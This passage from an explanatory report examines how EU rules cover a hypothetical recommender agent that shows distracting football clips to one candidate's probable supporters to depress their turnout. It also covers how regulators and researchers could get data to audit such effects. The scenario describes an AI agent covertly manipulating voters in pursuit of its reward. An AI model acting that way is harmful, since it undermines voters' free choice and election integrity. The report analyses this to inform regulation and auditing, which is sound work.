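Platforms also carry out these risk assessments themselves. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* calls the record in recent Romanian, German and Polish elections sobering. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* finds no substantive progress in the reports that platforms published in November 2025. The Act's strictest duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a campaign's own app would almost certainly not be covered.

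The EU's regulation on political advertising could apply to that app. According to the guidelines, it covers messages by or for political actors, unless they are purely private or commercial, and messages that are both likely and designed to influence voting. If Adams's party pays to show voters football clips, the clips are probably political advertising under the first criterion, whatever their content. If a platform's own agent recommends them, only the second criterion could apply, and the platform could argue that nobody designed the clips or their selection to affect the vote.

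Where it applies, the regulation also restricts targeting. Online political advertisers need people's explicit consent to target them using their personal data, and may not profile them using sensitive data such as political opinions. An agent that shows clips only to Baker's probable supporters would have trouble meeting either condition. These restrictions suit distraction better than rules about false content do, because they govern who receives a message rather than what it says.

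Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models are supposed to assess harmful manipulation. The code's definition includes strategically distorting the behaviour of large populations through personalized targeting, with particular weight on influence that people can't reasonably detect. An agent that distracts Baker's supporters would arguably qualify, but the code covers powerful general models, not a small system that ranks videos. The AI Act itself lists systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election" as high-risk. That description fits an agent rewarded for vote share quite well, but not one that a company trains on viewing time.

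### Who has the data

*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways researchers can get data for studying these risks under the Digital Services Act. They can ask a platform for data that is already public, or they can have a regulator vet them and then request data that the platform holds privately. The second route opened on 29 October 2025, according to the Communications Regulation Commission's *Technical conditions and procedures under which providers of very large online platforms*. It will soon matter for chatbots too, because the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026 and it must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

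Vetted researchers can request data that a platform already holds, but they have no right to make it run an experiment. If the platform never kept a holdout group, they have no holdout data to request. The Commission's guidelines, however, suggest randomized tests of measures that protect elections. A platform that followed this advice could create the records an auditor needs, for example by showing a voting reminder to a random subset of users.

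Requests must also be limited, necessary and proportionate. A holdout study can meet that standard fairly easily because the final analysis needs only eight numbers: how many of Adams's and Baker's predicted supporters voted and how many did not, with the agent's feed and without it. A trusted organization could match the names, return those totals and delete the rest. Predicting party support is harder to justify because European data protection law treats political opinions as sensitive. This protection hinders an agent from singling out Baker's supporters, but it also makes it harder for an auditor to check whether the agent has done so.

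The main obstacle is that turnout records and platform data are accessible in different places. In much of the United States, researchers can find out who voted, but federal law gives them no general right to a platform's private data. In the EU they have that right, but many member states do not release individual turnout records. An auditor there may be able to show that Baker's supporters stopped seeing election news but be unable to find out whether they voted.
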